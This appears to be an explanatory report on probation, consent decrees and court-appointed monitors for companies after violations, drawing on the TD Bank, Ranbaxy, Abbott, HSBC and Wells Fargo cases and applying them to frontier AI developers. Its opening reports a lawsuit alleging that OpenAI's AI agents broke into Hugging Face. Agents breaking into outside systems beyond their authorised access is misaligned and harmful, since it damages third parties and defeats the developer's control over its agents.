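# Probation and mandatory third-party review for AI developers after safety violations

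## What probation and mandatory outside review are

Probation and mandatory outside review are sanctions for companies that have broken a law or a safety rule. A court, prosecutor or regulator lets the company stay in business if it meets certain conditions for a fixed period. The company usually has to fix whatever allowed the violation, pay outsiders to examine the fixes, and face a heavier penalty if it doesn't comply. US authorities have imposed such terms on banks, drug makers, exporters, an aircraft manufacturer and software companies. The question of whether to apply them to AI developers became pressing in November 2026, when California sued OpenAI because the company's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

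Probation and mandatory outside review shift the burden of proof to a company after a violation, whereas a fine punishes it for what it has already done. Normally, an authority that wants to restrain a company must show that the company is unsafe or is breaking the law. It has to notice the problem, gather evidence about a business that the company knows far better, and win if the company contests the case. After a breach, the company must show that it is safe, and it has to do so through outsiders because its own word no longer counts for much. Veronica Root Martinez, a law professor at Duke University, writes in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Independent Monitorships, Corporate Culture, and the Limits of Compliance Reform* (2026) that authorities impose monitors precisely when they lack confidence that a company can fix itself.

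The case of TD Bank, the US arm of Canada's Toronto-Dominion Bank, shows how far the burden of proof can shift to an offender. In October 2024 the bank pleaded guilty to a conspiracy that included failing to keep an adequate programme against money laundering. The Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2024) requires it to pay for an outside monitor for three years. If the monitor concludes after the last review that the programme is still not "reasonably designed and implemented", prosecutors may extend the monitorship or declare that the bank has broken the agreement. They do not have to show that anyone laundered money in the meantime. The guilty plea relieved the government of having to prove the original offence, and for the term of the agreement most of the burden of proof is on the bank.

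### The legal forms and who can impose them

Only a court can create a consent decree. A government agency brings a case, the two sides negotiate terms, and a judge enters them as a court order. If the company later breaks a term, the agency can ask the judge to hold the company in contempt instead of bringing a new case under the original law. The judge can then fine the company or tighten the order.

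Corporate probation also comes from a court, but as a criminal sentence, so it requires a conviction. Federal judges use chapter 8 of the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025), which covers organizations. Judges must order probation in some cases. The Commission's *2008 Federal Sentencing Guidelines Manual*, for example, requires it for a company with 50 or more employees that has no effective compliance programme at sentencing. Under the Commission's *2006 Federal Sentencing Guidelines*, every term of probation bars the company from committing another federal, state or local crime. Judges have more freedom over the other conditions. According to the Commission's *Recommended Conditions of Probation* (2013), a judge may have the company submit a compliance programme to the court and pay to publicize its offence, conviction and punishment. The 2008 manual also lists periodic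 reports to the court or a probation officer.

Prosecutors can resolve a case without a conviction through a deferred prosecution agreement. They file charges, put them on hold, and drop them if the company meets set terms for a set time. The company normally signs a statement of facts. If it then breaks the terms, prosecutors can resume the case, which the signed statement makes easier to prove.

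An agency with its own power to penalize can settle through a consent order, which binds the company without a trial. In *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2023), FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that polices money laundering, settled with the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which admitted only the facts it had admitted in a criminal plea the same day. A consent order can also give the regulator a say in how a company is managed. In its order against TD Bank, the OCC (2024), the federal regulator of national banks, required a written plan of corrective action that the bank's board could adopt only after the examiner in charge had stated in writing that there was no objection to it.

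Agencies can sometimes require monitors without a statute that mentions them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, has required monitors in settlements since the early 1990s. In civil suits, it relies on a general power to seek "any equitable relief" that helps investors, as Frank (2019) explains for StoneTurn, a firm that works as a monitor.

A conditional licence lets a company operate, sell or release something only while the company meets stated conditions. The authority that grants the licence can also withdraw it, which gives the authority strong leverage, but only where the law requires a licence. In US export control, for example, every export licence can be revised, suspended or revoked under eCFR's *Protective administrative measures*. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs the system, can also, for up to two years, make keeping a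 licence conditional on paying a fine.

BIS also uses suspended sanctions, which are penalties that an authority has imposed but will not carry out unless the company breaks its terms again. Under the same BIS rules, the bureau can suspend all or part of a fine during probation and collect it if the company fails to meet the conditions. It can also suspend part of an export ban, but it must then write the length of the suspension and any probation conditions into the order. An agency can impose this kind of probation without a criminal conviction.

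Authorities often combine these forms. On the day of TD Bank's plea, the Treasury Department (2024) announced a separate $1.3 billion FinCEN penalty and a four-year monitor, in addition to the three-year monitor that the bank had agreed with prosecutors to accept. The OCC and the Federal Reserve also settled with the banking group.

### Monitors and auditors

These outsiders' titles are a poor guide to what they do. In a memorandum on civil settlements, the Department of Justice used "monitor" for any third party who checks compliance with a settlement, even one the settlement calls a trustee or an auditor. Frank (2021) lists other titles, including "Independent Review Organizations", "Integrity Monitors" and, in Britain, "Skilled Persons".

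An auditor checks a company against a fixed standard, such as whether it filed the reports, kept the records and trained the staff that a rule requires. A monitor judges whether the company's whole system for obeying the law works, and recommends changes where it does not. The titles "assessor" and "consultant" also recur in settlements. An assessor examines a programme at set intervals and reports on it, which is close to an auditor's job, while a consultant advises the company on what to build.

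*What Does it Mean to be a Monitor?*, an earlier essay by Root, the same Duke professor, distinguishes two kinds of settlement in much the same way. The Federal Trade Commission's 2016 settlement with Herbalife, a seller of nutrition products, gave the outsider a detailed list of things to verify, most of which Root considers fairly clear-cut. The other kind, which Root calls a corporate compliance monitorship, has no such list. The monitor looks for the root cause of the misconduct and then works out recommendations with the company, which had to agree to the arrangement before knowing what the recommendations would be. Root adds that a court would find it harder to tell whether this kind of monitorship had succeeded.

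An audit is only as good as the standard it applies, and in a young industry that standard may be incomplete or missing. A monitor can work without a standard, but the company and the public have to accept that person's judgment.

### From violation to release

TD Bank's plea papers describe a monitorship in unusual detail. Two agencies had taken action over the bank's controls in 2013. According to the Department of Justice, the bank made no substantive update to its transaction monitoring system from at least 2014 to 2022, and customers laundered about $671 million through its accounts. The resulting order imposed a $500,000 fine and a forfeiture of about $452 million on the bank, a penalty of about $1.43 billion on its US holding company, and obligations lasting five years. The five years start when the charges are filed or the monitor is hired, whichever is later, so the bank gains nothing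 by hiring slowly. If the bank sells a relevant part of the business, the buyer takes on the obligations.

Galeotti's *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters* (2025) sets out Justice Department policy on choosing the outside reviewer, or monitor. The company proposes three to five candidates and says which one it prefers, and prosecutors interview them and recommend one. Candidates must certify that they have had no recent ties to the company, and the company must promise not to employ the monitor for two years afterwards.

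The monitor then writes a work plan, and prosecutors settle any dispute about it. In the attachments to the TD Bank plea, the Department of Justice gave the monitor access to documents, facilities and employees, including those outside the United States. The monitor may rely on the bank's own audits if they seem trustworthy, and does not have to look at every business line or reinvestigate the original crime. The bank can withhold material it believes is legally privileged, but it must try to resolve the matter with the monitor and, if that fails, explain why to prosecutors in writing.

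The first review ends in a report with recommendations. The bank has 150 days to carry them out. If it thinks one is impractical or too expensive, it has 60 days to object, and it must propose another way of reaching the same goal. The bank and the reviewer then have 45 days to agree before the dispute goes to prosecutors. The bank does not have to carry out a contested recommendation while prosecutors consider it, but they may take its reasons for refusing into account when they decide whether it has kept the agreement. Two follow-up reviews repeat the process with slightly shorter deadlines.

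| Stage of the TD Bank monitorship | Deadline | Latest day, counted from the monitor's hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Work plan | 60 days after hiring | 60 |
| First review begins | 120 days after hiring | 120 |
| First report | 150 days after the review begins | 270 |
| Second review begins | 180 days after the first report | 450 |
| Second report | 120 days after the review begins | 570 |
| Third review begins | 150 days after the second report | 720 |
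| Third report | 120 days after the review begins | 840 |
| Final certification | 30 days before the three years end | about 1,065 |

If everyone uses the full time allowed, the bank must finish the first set of changes by day 420 and the second review starts on day 450, so the monitor can test whether the changes work. But the process is slow. Nine months may pass before the bank receives its first recommendation, and well over a year before anyone from outside checks the result. The intervals also seem to depend little on the facts of the case, since the Department of Justice (2021) had used the same ones in a plea agreement with NatWest Markets, a British bank that had committed trading fraud.

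The Department of Justice requires the TD Bank monitor to report immediately to the bank's responsible officer and to prosecutors if the monitor sees a high likelihood of new misconduct. If the misconduct involves senior managers or obstruction of justice, the monitor should generally report only to prosecutors. The monitor's written reports stay confidential unless prosecutors decide otherwise, the bank and the monitor agree to publish them, or the law requires disclosure.

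At the end of the monitorship, the monitor certifies whether the programme is reasonably designed and implemented to prevent and detect violations. That standard is the main release criterion, a condition the company must meet for the special supervision to end. The monitor judges the programme itself, so a period without known violations would not be enough. Senior executives, including the chief executive, must sign their own certificate, which the agreement brings under the federal law against false statements. If the monitor will not certify, prosecutors can extend the monitorship within the five-year term or declare a breach.

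Supervision can also loosen before its term ends. NatWest Markets agreed to a three-year monitor in 2021, with a clause for ending the monitorship early. A 2025 amendment shifted much of the checking to the company that had broken the law. The Department of Justice (2025) had the company carry out a first review and a follow-up itself and report the results. If the company hires consultants to help, it must let prosecutors talk to them.

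### How this differs from a routine audit

Many companies undergo outside review without having done anything wrong. A listed company has an accounting firm audit its books every year, and bank examiners visit well-run banks as well as badly run ones. These routine reviews cover every company in a class and recur on a schedule. Review after a violation applies to one named company for a limited time. The authority approves the reviewer, tailors the review to the particular failure, and can impose a penalty. This review does not replace routine checks. TD Bank, for example, must keep up its ordinary internal testing and audits while the monitor is there.

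Some arrangements fall in between. Alonso, in *What Does It Mean to be a Monitor? (Revisited)*, describes "integrity monitors" who are appointed to prevent a violation when none has occurred. Root describes organizations that discover misconduct and voluntarily hire an investigator to regain public trust. Neither arrangement is a sanction, because no authority ordered it and a bad review carries no penalty. By the same reasoning, a law that requires every large AI developer to hire an auditor each year creates routine review, however strict the audit.

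### What there is to check at a frontier AI developer

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each law sets its own threshold, based on computing power, revenue or spending.

A company first trains a model by running very large amounts of data through thousands of specialized chips, which adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts and responds well. The company then trains it further on tasks, with rewards for good results. A reviewer could check the records of what went into a training run and who approved it, and could also check how well the company protects the finished model from theft.

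Staff test a model during and after training. They measure whether it could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computers, and whether it deceives its users or evades controls. They often run these tests on computers they have tried to isolate from the internet. A reviewer could ask whether the isolation holds, whether staff ran the tests before the decisions that depended on them, and whether the company reported bad results as faithfully as good ones.

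Employees may use a new model inside the company before the public can, for instance to write software or run experiments. Agents do much of this work. They are models that carry out long tasks on computers with little step-by-step direction. Companies monitor their agents by logging what they do and having people or other models check the logs for problems. A reviewer needs to know which agents the company monitors, what permissions they hold, and how fast someone can stop one.

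A company can release a model to the public in two main ways. If it runs the model on its own computers and sells access, it can restrict or withdraw the model later, so an authority can order it to. If it publishes the model for download, an authority cannot recall the copies people have downloaded. After release, and sometimes before, the company may have to report serious incidents to a government. A reviewer can compare those reports with the company's internal logs.

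Finally, a developer's safety framework sets out in writing how it tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. This is the closest thing most developers have to a fixed standard, and an auditor could check whether the company follows it. But because the developer writes the framework, it could write a weak one, follow it fully, and pass the audit. Only a reviewer with a monitor's wider mandate could object that the framework itself is inadequate.

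## Drug and infant formula makers: the Ranbaxy and Abbott consent decrees

Drug makers, like AI developers that test their own models, produce most of the evidence about the safety of their products. When a regulator catches a company falsifying some of that evidence, the regulator has to doubt the rest. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faced this problem with Ranbaxy Laboratories, an Indian maker of generic drugs. In 2022 it faced a different problem with Abbott, whose contaminated plant in Michigan made infant formula that American families could not easily replace.

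### False data and the first sanctions

In August 2005 FDA received information suggesting fraud at two Ranbaxy plants in India, at Paonta Sahib and Dewas. Much of the evidence it later found concerned stability tests, which show how long a drug keeps its strength and purity. A company stores samples at a set temperature and humidity and tests them at intervals of several months. In February 2006 inspectors at Paonta Sahib found hundreds of samples in refrigerators, where drugs normally decay more slowly, and no record of how long they had been there. Ranbaxy had also misreported when it did the tests. FDA (2009) told the company's chief executive that staff had in many cases done the 3-, 6- and 9-month tests on the same day or within a few days of each other. Employees had also signed for manufacturing steps on days they were not at the plant. According to the Justice Department's *U.S.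 Files Consent Decree for Permanent Injunction Against Pharmaceutical Ranbaxy Laboratories*, the company submitted results for samples that did not exist.

Ranbaxy had already paid consultants to check these plants, but the company decided what to do about their findings. According to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty*, consultants told the company about manufacturing violations in 2003 and 2005, but it still sold adulterated drugs made at Paonta Sahib in 2005 and 2006. (In US law, "adulterated" covers any drug made without proper controls.) After FDA sent a warning letter in June 2006, another consultant helped Ranbaxy check its stability data. They found 1,676 errors in 15 approved drug applications, and Ranbaxy sent FDA corrected reports. FDA then compared two sets of corrected reports for the same batches of simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, and found that some test results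 differed and that only one set disclosed that samples had spent up to 116 days in a refrigerator.

In September 2008 FDA placed more than 30 generic drugs from the two plants on import alert. Officials said in FDA's *Transcript of Media Briefing on Ranbaxy Labs* (2008) that they would hold the drugs at the border and could refuse them entry unless Ranbaxy showed that they met US requirements. FDA could shift the burden of proof to Ranbaxy in this way without a court order and without showing that any pill was defective. It objected to how Ranbaxy made the drugs, though every product it had tested had met its specifications and it had seen no evidence of harm to patients.

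A reporter at the briefing pointed out that patients might not notice if a pill contained too little medicine, so reports of side effects could miss the problem. An FDA official agreed that this was hard to detect and said that was why laboratory testing mattered. But a laboratory can test only a small share of the pills a company sells, and for the rest FDA depended on Ranbaxy's own records. Another reporter asked why FDA had waited more than two years after its first warning letter. Officials answered that they had given the company a chance to fix the problems and had not thought them serious enough for an import alert until the 2008 inspections.

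In February 2009 FDA also applied its application integrity policy to Paonta Sahib. Under this 1991 policy, FDA stops its normal scientific review of a plant's drug applications until it has established whether their data are valid. A company usually cannot fix an application by replacing the false data. It has to file a new one, identify what was false in the old one, and have its president or chief executive certify that the new one is accurate. FDA can apply the policy without going to court, and each month of delay costs the company sales of future products.

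Companies can stay under the policy for a long time. FDA's *Application Integrity Policy List* gives dates for four firms that FDA added after the start of 2004 and later removed. They spent between 18 months and 10 years on the list. Eleven firms remained on it in August 2026, five of them out of business. Ranbaxy's Paonta Sahib plant was still listed, more than 17 years after FDA added it.

### What the 2012 decree required

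The import alert and the integrity policy kept Ranbaxy's drugs and applications out of the United States. The U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland's *Consent Decree of Permanent Injunction* (2012), which the company agreed to in January 2012 without admitting any of the allegations, set detailed conditions for its return. The decree also bound three executives personally, though two of them had started their jobs after the alleged violations. Ranbaxy could not make drugs for the US market at Paonta Sahib or Dewas until an outside expert and FDA had both cleared the plant. An American court has little direct power over a factory in India, but FDA could keep Ranbaxy's drugs out of the United States, where the company wanted to sell them.

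To resume production for the US market at a plant, Ranbaxy had to hire a manufacturing expert who had no personal or financial ties to the company beyond the contract. The expert inspected the plant and certified to FDA that Ranbaxy had corrected every violation brought to its attention since August 2003, and that the plant's controls were adequate to keep it in compliance. Ranbaxy then reported its own corrections. FDA could inspect the plant before deciding, and production could restart only after FDA gave written notice.

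A data expert first had to find out how the applications had been falsified, under a plan that FDA had to approve. This meant interviewing current and former employees, identifying the managers in charge at the time, and checking whether they still had influence over data. The expert then audited every affected application and sent the reports to FDA and Ranbaxy simultaneously, so the company could not edit them first. Ranbaxy generally had to withdraw any application that contained an important false statement or a pattern of unreliable data serious enough to affect approval. It also had to remove from authority anyone who had knowingly directed or condoned the falsification.

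| Activity | Outside expert | Ranbaxy | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making drugs for the US market at Paonta Sahib or Dewas | Certifies that the plant has corrected past violations and can stay in compliance | Reports its corrections | Gives written clearance, after an inspection if it wants one |
| Getting an application with Dewas data reviewed | Completes the inquiry at Dewas and audits that application | Withdraws the application if the data are false | Clears applications one at a time |
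| Getting an application with Paonta Sahib data reviewed | Completes the inquiry there and audits all the plant's applications | Withdraws false applications and carries out a corrective plan | Clears all the plant's applications together |
| Filing a new application from any Ranbaxy plant | No certificate needed once the data reliability office is running | The office audits and certifies the data | Reviews as usual |

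The all-or-nothing rule for Paonta Sahib was much stricter, because one unfinished audit could hold up every other application from the plant. Any application that the expert had not audited within four years would lapse. Delay could also be expensive for Ranbaxy because the first company to apply to sell a generic drug can win 180 days in which FDA approves no competing copies. Ranbaxy immediately gave up its claim to that period for three drugs, and it would lose its claim for five others if it missed certain dates.

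Ranbaxy also had to set up an Office of Data Reliability in the United States. The office audited every application before submission, including those from plants with no known problems. Its head reported directly to Ranbaxy's managing director, could block an application, and had to certify that the data were accurate and complete. If the head recommended that the managing director discipline someone or withdraw an application, the head had to tell FDA within five days. The office also handled reports from a hotline that employees could use anonymously.

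FDA had less say in choosing Ranbaxy's experts than prosecutors have in choosing a monitor like TD Bank's. Ranbaxy picked the experts and only had to tell FDA who they were within 15 days of hiring them. FDA relied instead on controls over their work. An expert had to notify FDA of any dispute with Ranbaxy within 15 days, and could meet FDA without the company present.

Ranbaxy agreed in advance to pay $15,000 for each violation, another $15,000 for each day the violation lasted, and twice the retail value of any unlawful drug it shipped from the covered plants, up to a total of $10 million a year. A false statement in an application could cost it up to $3 million, with a separate limit of $30 million a year. Ranbaxy also paid FDA for the supervision, initially at $87.57 an hour for inspections.

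These ceilings were low for a company that agreed to pay $500 million the following year, and FDA's power over sales probably mattered more. FDA could order Ranbaxy to stop production, recall drugs or bring another plant under the decree, and the company had to comply even while it challenged the order in court. The U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland would review only the written record FDA had used and decide only whether FDA had acted arbitrarily.

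Unlike TD Bank's monitorship, the decree had no fixed term. Ranbaxy could ask the court to end it once the company had met the restart conditions and then kept the covered plants in continuous compliance for at least 60 months, and the government promised not to oppose the request. After FDA cleared a plant, an outside auditor had to inspect manufacturing there every six months for a year and then annually for at least four more years. Audits of the data also lasted at least five years.

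### What happened next

By August 2012, FDA had withdrawn 27 of Ranbaxy's applications at the company's request, according to *Citing Consent Decree, Ranbaxy Withdraws Dozens of Generic Drug Registrations* (Gaffney, 2012).

The criminal case ended in May 2013, sixteen months after the decree, so FDA did not have to wait for a conviction to supervise the company. Ranbaxy's US subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies, three for adulterated drugs and four for false statements to FDA. It admitted, for example, that it kept distributing a batch of an acne drug for 13 months after learning it had failed a stability test. The criminal fine and forfeiture came to $150 million, and Ranbaxy agreed to pay another $350 million to settle claims that it caused false billing of government health programmes. HHS OIG's *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million* (2013)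 called this the largest drug safety settlement with a generic manufacturer up to that time. About $48.6 million went to Dinesh Thakur, a former Ranbaxy executive who brought the civil case as a whistleblower.

The problems extended beyond the two original plants. FDA inspected Ranbaxy's Mohali plant in September and December 2012 and added it to the decree in September 2013. It acted much faster at Toansa, which made 70 to 75% of Ranbaxy's active ingredients according to GaBI Online's *FDA issues Ranbaxy with Form 483 for violations at Toansa plant* (2014). Inspectors found that staff there had retested failed ingredients to get acceptable results and had not reported or investigated the failures. The inspection ended on January 11, 2014, and twelve days later FDA (2014) banned Toansa's ingredients from the US market, including those that Ranbaxy used at its New Jersey factory. The original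 decree had come almost six years after FDA's 2006 inspection of Paonta Sahib.

European regulators inspected the Toansa plant themselves and announced in June 2014 that it had deficiencies but posed no risk to public health, while FDA kept its ban, according to *As EMA Gives Ranbaxy Facility Banned by FDA the All-Clear* (Gaffney, 2014). The Europeans seem to have been judging whether the drugs had endangered patients, whereas Ranbaxy had to satisfy FDA that the plant's controls would keep it in compliance from then on.

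Sun Pharmaceutical Industries, another Indian drug maker, completed its takeover of Ranbaxy in March 2015 and inherited the decree. FDA let the Mohali plant resume production in March 2017, but found serious violations when it inspected the plant again in August 2022. FDA's *Consent Decree Correspondence / Non-Compliance Letter* (2023) described traces of an antipsychotic drug in tablets of another medicine. An employee had recorded taking water samples at times when badge records placed the employee in a different building. The decree's reporting system was meant for problems like this. In 2020 the head of data reliability had received reports that staff were backdating records, but had not investigated them thoroughly.

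FDA again ordered Sun to hire an outside expert for its Mohali plant. This time, for at least 12 months, the expert had to watch the manufacture and testing of all drugs bound for the United States and certify every batch before release. Sun had already paused production of US-bound drugs there, according to Fierce Pharma's *FDA orders Sun to hire manufacturing consultant for troubled plant*.

The decree seems to have restricted Ranbaxy more effectively than it reformed the company. It gave FDA a quick way to extend a ban to another plant, and the outside expert's certificate made it harder to reopen a plant too early. But two years after the decree, FDA found staff at Toansa hiding failed tests, and ten years after it, FDA found unreliable records at Mohali. The decree did not initially cover either plant, so these failures do not show that the experts did poor work at Paonta Sahib and Dewas.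 However, FDA had agreed to lift the integrity policy at Paonta Sahib once Ranbaxy met the data requirements there, and the plant was still on the list in 2026, which suggests that Ranbaxy never met them.

Mohali is the more troubling case, because the decree's manufacturing rules had applied there for almost nine years by August 2022. Outside auditors should have inspected the plant at least six times in the five years after it reopened, yet FDA's own inspectors found problems going back to 2020. Sun may share the blame. FDA's *Regulatory Actions Against Ranbaxy and Sun Pharma* includes warning letters in 2015 and 2022 about Sun's Halol plant, which never belonged to Ranbaxy. Pharma Manufacturing's *Not a good week for India's Sun Pharma and API manufacturer Hikal* (2025) reports that Halol was under an import alert by September 2025. Close supervision also turns up violations that FDA might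 miss elsewhere, and Ranbaxy might have behaved worse without the decree. One company's record cannot settle how well FDA decrees work in general, but more than a decade into this one, FDA was still unwilling to let Mohali release a batch on the plant's assurance alone.

### Abbott and the infant formula shortage

FDA could keep most of Ranbaxy's drugs out because other companies made the same ones. It had much less freedom with Abbott's infant formula plant in Sturgis, Michigan. According to an FDA statement archived by the American Presidency Project, an inspection of the plant that began on January 31, 2022 found *Cronobacter sakazakii*, a bacterium that can cause severe illness in infants. Abbott recalled some of its powdered formula in February and voluntarily closed the plant during the inspection. Abbott (2022) stressed that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had ended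 its investigation without finding a link between the company's formula and the infants' illnesses. By May the country was short of formula, and the government wanted the plant open again.

On May 16, the Justice Department (2022) filed a complaint against Abbott and a proposed consent decree that Abbott had already agreed to. To reopen the plant under the decree, Abbott had to clean and sanitize the building and equipment, revise its staff training, product testing and checks for bacteria in the plant, and hire an independent expert to review its processes, according to KVIA's *Judge signs off on steps troubled baby formula manufacturer must take*. If Abbott found contamination again, it had to notify FDA and identify the cause before resuming production, according to an FDA statement quoted in Food Safety News' *Infant formula producer says it will reopen manufacturing facility*. Abbott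 said that it could restart within two weeks of FDA's approval and that formula would take another six to eight weeks to reach the shelves. The plant restarted in June.

The government and Abbott reached this settlement three and a half months after the inspection began. They could move much faster than in the Ranbaxy case partly because the complaint concerned insanitary conditions. Abbott had to show that the plant was clean and its tests were sound, but nobody had to audit years of old data for fraud. The shortage also gave officials a strong reason to settle quickly. Both companies lost money while Paonta Sahib was shut out and Sturgis was closed, but American patients could buy Ranbaxy's drugs from other manufacturers, whereas parents had to hunt for formula.

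A regulator in that position cannot credibly threaten to keep a supplier closed for long. Since 2008, FDA has let essential products through under closer supervision while looking for other sources. Before the import alert on Ranbaxy, FDA checked whether other manufacturers could replace each of the drugs. It found that only Ranbaxy supplied one of them, an antiviral capsule, and let that drug in while asking the company for extra safety and quality measures. When FDA applied the integrity policy in 2009, it similarly reserved the right to review an application early if this was clearly in the interest of public health. When it banned Toansa's ingredients in 2014, it said it might modify the order if a medically necessary drug ran short. The 2012 decree also exempted one application, for a generic version of the cholesterol drug Lipitor, from the data audits, but the parties did not explain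 why, and the reason may have been unrelated to supply.

In the Abbott case, FDA also worked on the supply of formula from other sources. On the day of the proposed decree, it announced guidance that relaxed some rules on importing and producing infant formula, according to Food Safety Magazine's *FDA allows Abbott Nutrition to resume production, releases industry guidance*. Abbott itself was importing formula from its plant in Ireland.

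Exceptions for essential products weaken the sanction for the products the public can least do without, and a company that expects an exception has less reason to fear a ban. Supervision makes up for this only if the outside expert is competent and FDA is prepared to halt production again when the expert finds a problem. Alternative supplies give a regulator more leverage than supervision does, because they let it close the plant, but they take time to arrange. FDA confirmed that substitutes existed before it blocked Ranbaxy's drugs in 2008, but in 2022 it was still easing import rules for formula three months after Abbott's Sturgis plant had closed.

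## Banks: the HSBC monitor and the Wells Fargo growth cap

A regulator can rarely close a large bank because too many people depend on it, which is much the same reason FDA wanted Abbott's formula plant running again. US authorities have looked for penalties that hurt a bank but let its customers keep using it. In 2012 prosecutors put HSBC, a British bank, under a monitor for five years and kept the option of pursuing criminal charges. In 2018 the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, stopped Wells Fargo from growing until the bank had reformed its management and outside reviewers had checked the reforms.

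### HSBC's five years under a monitor

Banks in the United States must identify their customers and watch for suspicious payments. HSBC's American bank did this so badly that drug traffickers laundered about $881 million through it, according to the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *United States of America v. HSBC Bank USA, N.A* (2017). HSBC also moved money for customers in countries under US sanctions. Lanny Breuer, the Justice Department official who announced the settlement, said in *Assistant Attorney General Lanny Breuer Speaks HSBC Press Conference* that HSBC had at least once told an Iranian bank how to format payment messages so that the United States would not block them. HSBC forfeited $1.256 billion and paid another $665 million in civil penalties, about $1.9 billion in all.

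In December 2012, HSBC signed a five-year deferred prosecution agreement covering four charges, rather than pleading guilty. The bank admitted the facts in a 30-page statement and promised dozens of changes to its controls. Prosecutors could revive the charges if they decided that HSBC had committed any new federal crime, deliberately misled them or broken the agreement in some other way. That decision was theirs alone and did not need a judge's approval.

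The monitor was Michael Cherkasky, a former New York prosecutor. His mandate covered the parent company and its subsidiaries, and he needed a large staff. He had to judge whether HSBC's controls worked and whether the bank was making the changes it had promised, and report to the bank and prosecutors.

Prosecutors summarized Cherkasky's first annual follow-up report in a letter to the trial court in April 2015, more than two years into the agreement. He thought that HSBC was acting in good faith and making real progress, but found that progress had sometimes been too slow and that the bank had "a substantial amount of work left to do to implement its written policies". Senior managers in one business line had failed to cooperate properly with reviews by HSBC's own compliance staff. This is worrying because those staff would have to do the checking once the monitor left. An audit of written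 policies would probably miss this kind of problem.

### Why the monitor's report stayed secret

The public knows this much only because Judge John Gleeson took on a supervisory role that turned out to exceed his authority. Prosecutors and HSBC expected a formality when they asked the trial court to put the case on hold. Gleeson instead approved the agreement on condition that he could supervise how they carried it out, and he demanded quarterly progress reports. After the April 2015 letter, he also ordered prosecutors to file the monitor's full report.

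Later that year Hubert Dean Moore Jr., who had complained about HSBC to a consumer protection agency, wrote to the court that the report might help his complaint. Gleeson treated the letter as a request to publish the report. Prosecutors and the bank objected, arguing that publication would make the monitor less effective and show criminals where HSBC's defences were weak. In response to these concerns, Gleeson blacked out parts of the report and withheld five of its six appendices, but in January 2016 he decided to release the rest. He put the release on hold while prosecutors and the bank appealed.

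In July 2017 the appeals court reversed the district judge. The public has a presumptive right to see a document only if it helps a court do its job, and the appeals court held that supervising a deferred prosecution agreement is not a court's job. Prosecutors decide whom to charge, so they also decide whether a company has kept its side of the agreement. A judge may check that the agreement is genuine, settle disputes that the parties bring, and step in on evidence of real impropriety, but the court did not count the bank's slow reform as impropriety.

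The Second Circuit distinguished two earlier cases in which it had treated outside reviewers' reports as court documents. One reviewer had investigated corruption in a union under a consent decree, and the others had checked conditions in a county's jails under a court-enforceable settlement. In both cases a court had a continuing role, so the reports mattered to its work. The legal form of a settlement can therefore determine whether the public sees the reviewer's findings. An authority that wants findings published under a deferred prosecution agreement has to require publication in the agreement. A member of the public can also request a report under the Freedom of Information Act, but the judges did not decide whether an exemption would let the Justice Department refuse.

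The case for secrecy is strongest for the details. A list of untested payment filters would help a money launderer, and employees may speak more freely to a monitor if they do not expect their words to be published. The case is much weaker for the monitor's overall verdict, because HSBC's customers and investors could have learned whether the bank was meeting its commitments without learning how to get around its controls. Gleeson attempted that compromise with his redactions.

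The agreement expired in December 2017, five months after the ruling. Prosecutors, who had the authority to judge HSBC's compliance, had not declared a breach, and they moved to have the charges dismissed. Nobody else could compare their decision with the monitor's reports.

### How the Wells Fargo cap worked

The Fed identified basic weaknesses in Wells Fargo's risk management in December 2012 and spent the next five years trying to correct them through private letters. In 2016 the public learned that employees, under pressure from sales quotas, had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. *The Real Wells Fargo* (2020), an investigation by the Democratic staff of the House Financial Services Committee, concluded that the private letters had allowed the problems to persist while customers remained exposed.

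The Fed changed its approach on February 2, 2018, when it announced in *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018) that the bank could not grow beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets. Wells Fargo would also replace four directors by the end of the year. It could still take deposits and make loans, so existing customers lost little. The Fed limited growth in particular because the bank had pursued it without making sure it could manage the risks.

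The Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist Issued Upon Consent* (2018) required the bank to write two plans, one to improve the board's oversight of managers and one to improve how the whole company handled legal and operational risks. The Fed had to accept both. Once the bank had adopted and carried out the plans, outside experts would review the results. The bank hired the experts, but the Fed could reject them and had to approve the scope of their work. If the Fed was satisfied with this first review, it would lift the cap.

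The rest of the order would stay in force until outsiders had reviewed the improvements a second time. This review would take place after the improvements had become part of the bank's normal business, and would check whether they worked and would last. The Fed thus kept some hold over the bank even after granting its main reward, which required only the first review. It could also order further reviews or impose tighter limits if progress was poor.

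The Fed measured Wells Fargo's size as an average over two consecutive quarters, so the bank could briefly exceed the limit if it came back down. The limit was a fixed dollar amount that did not rise with inflation or economic growth, so the cap became more expensive every year, whereas a fine costs the same however long a company takes to reform. For an AI developer, the nearest equivalent might be a cap on computing power or new releases.

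| Step | Timing under the order | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bank submits two plans | Within 60 days, by April 3, 2018 | Bank met the deadline, but the Fed rejected the plans in May 2018 and a revised version in March 2019 |
| Fed accepts the plans and the bank adopts them | Adoption within 10 days of approval | Bank still had no fully satisfactory plans in March 2020 |
| Outside experts complete the first review | By September 30, 2018 | Bank had sent the review to the Fed by late September 2024 |
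| Fed lifts the cap | When the Fed is satisfied with the first review | June 2025 |
| Outside experts complete the second review and the Fed ends the order | No date | March 2026 |

### Why it took seven years

Wells Fargo itself had asked for the September 2018 deadline, according to the House Financial Services Committee. Its board wanted managers to finish the reforms by the end of July 2018, less than six months after the order. The bank's internal auditors warned that this would leave too little time to check whether the changes worked. Fed staff also doubted the date and indicated they could be flexible. The board went ahead anyway, and the plans the bank submitted in April were so incomplete that Fed staff said they could not evaluate them. One director wondered afterwards whether the bank had "rushed the job in our zeal to clear this hurdle quickly".

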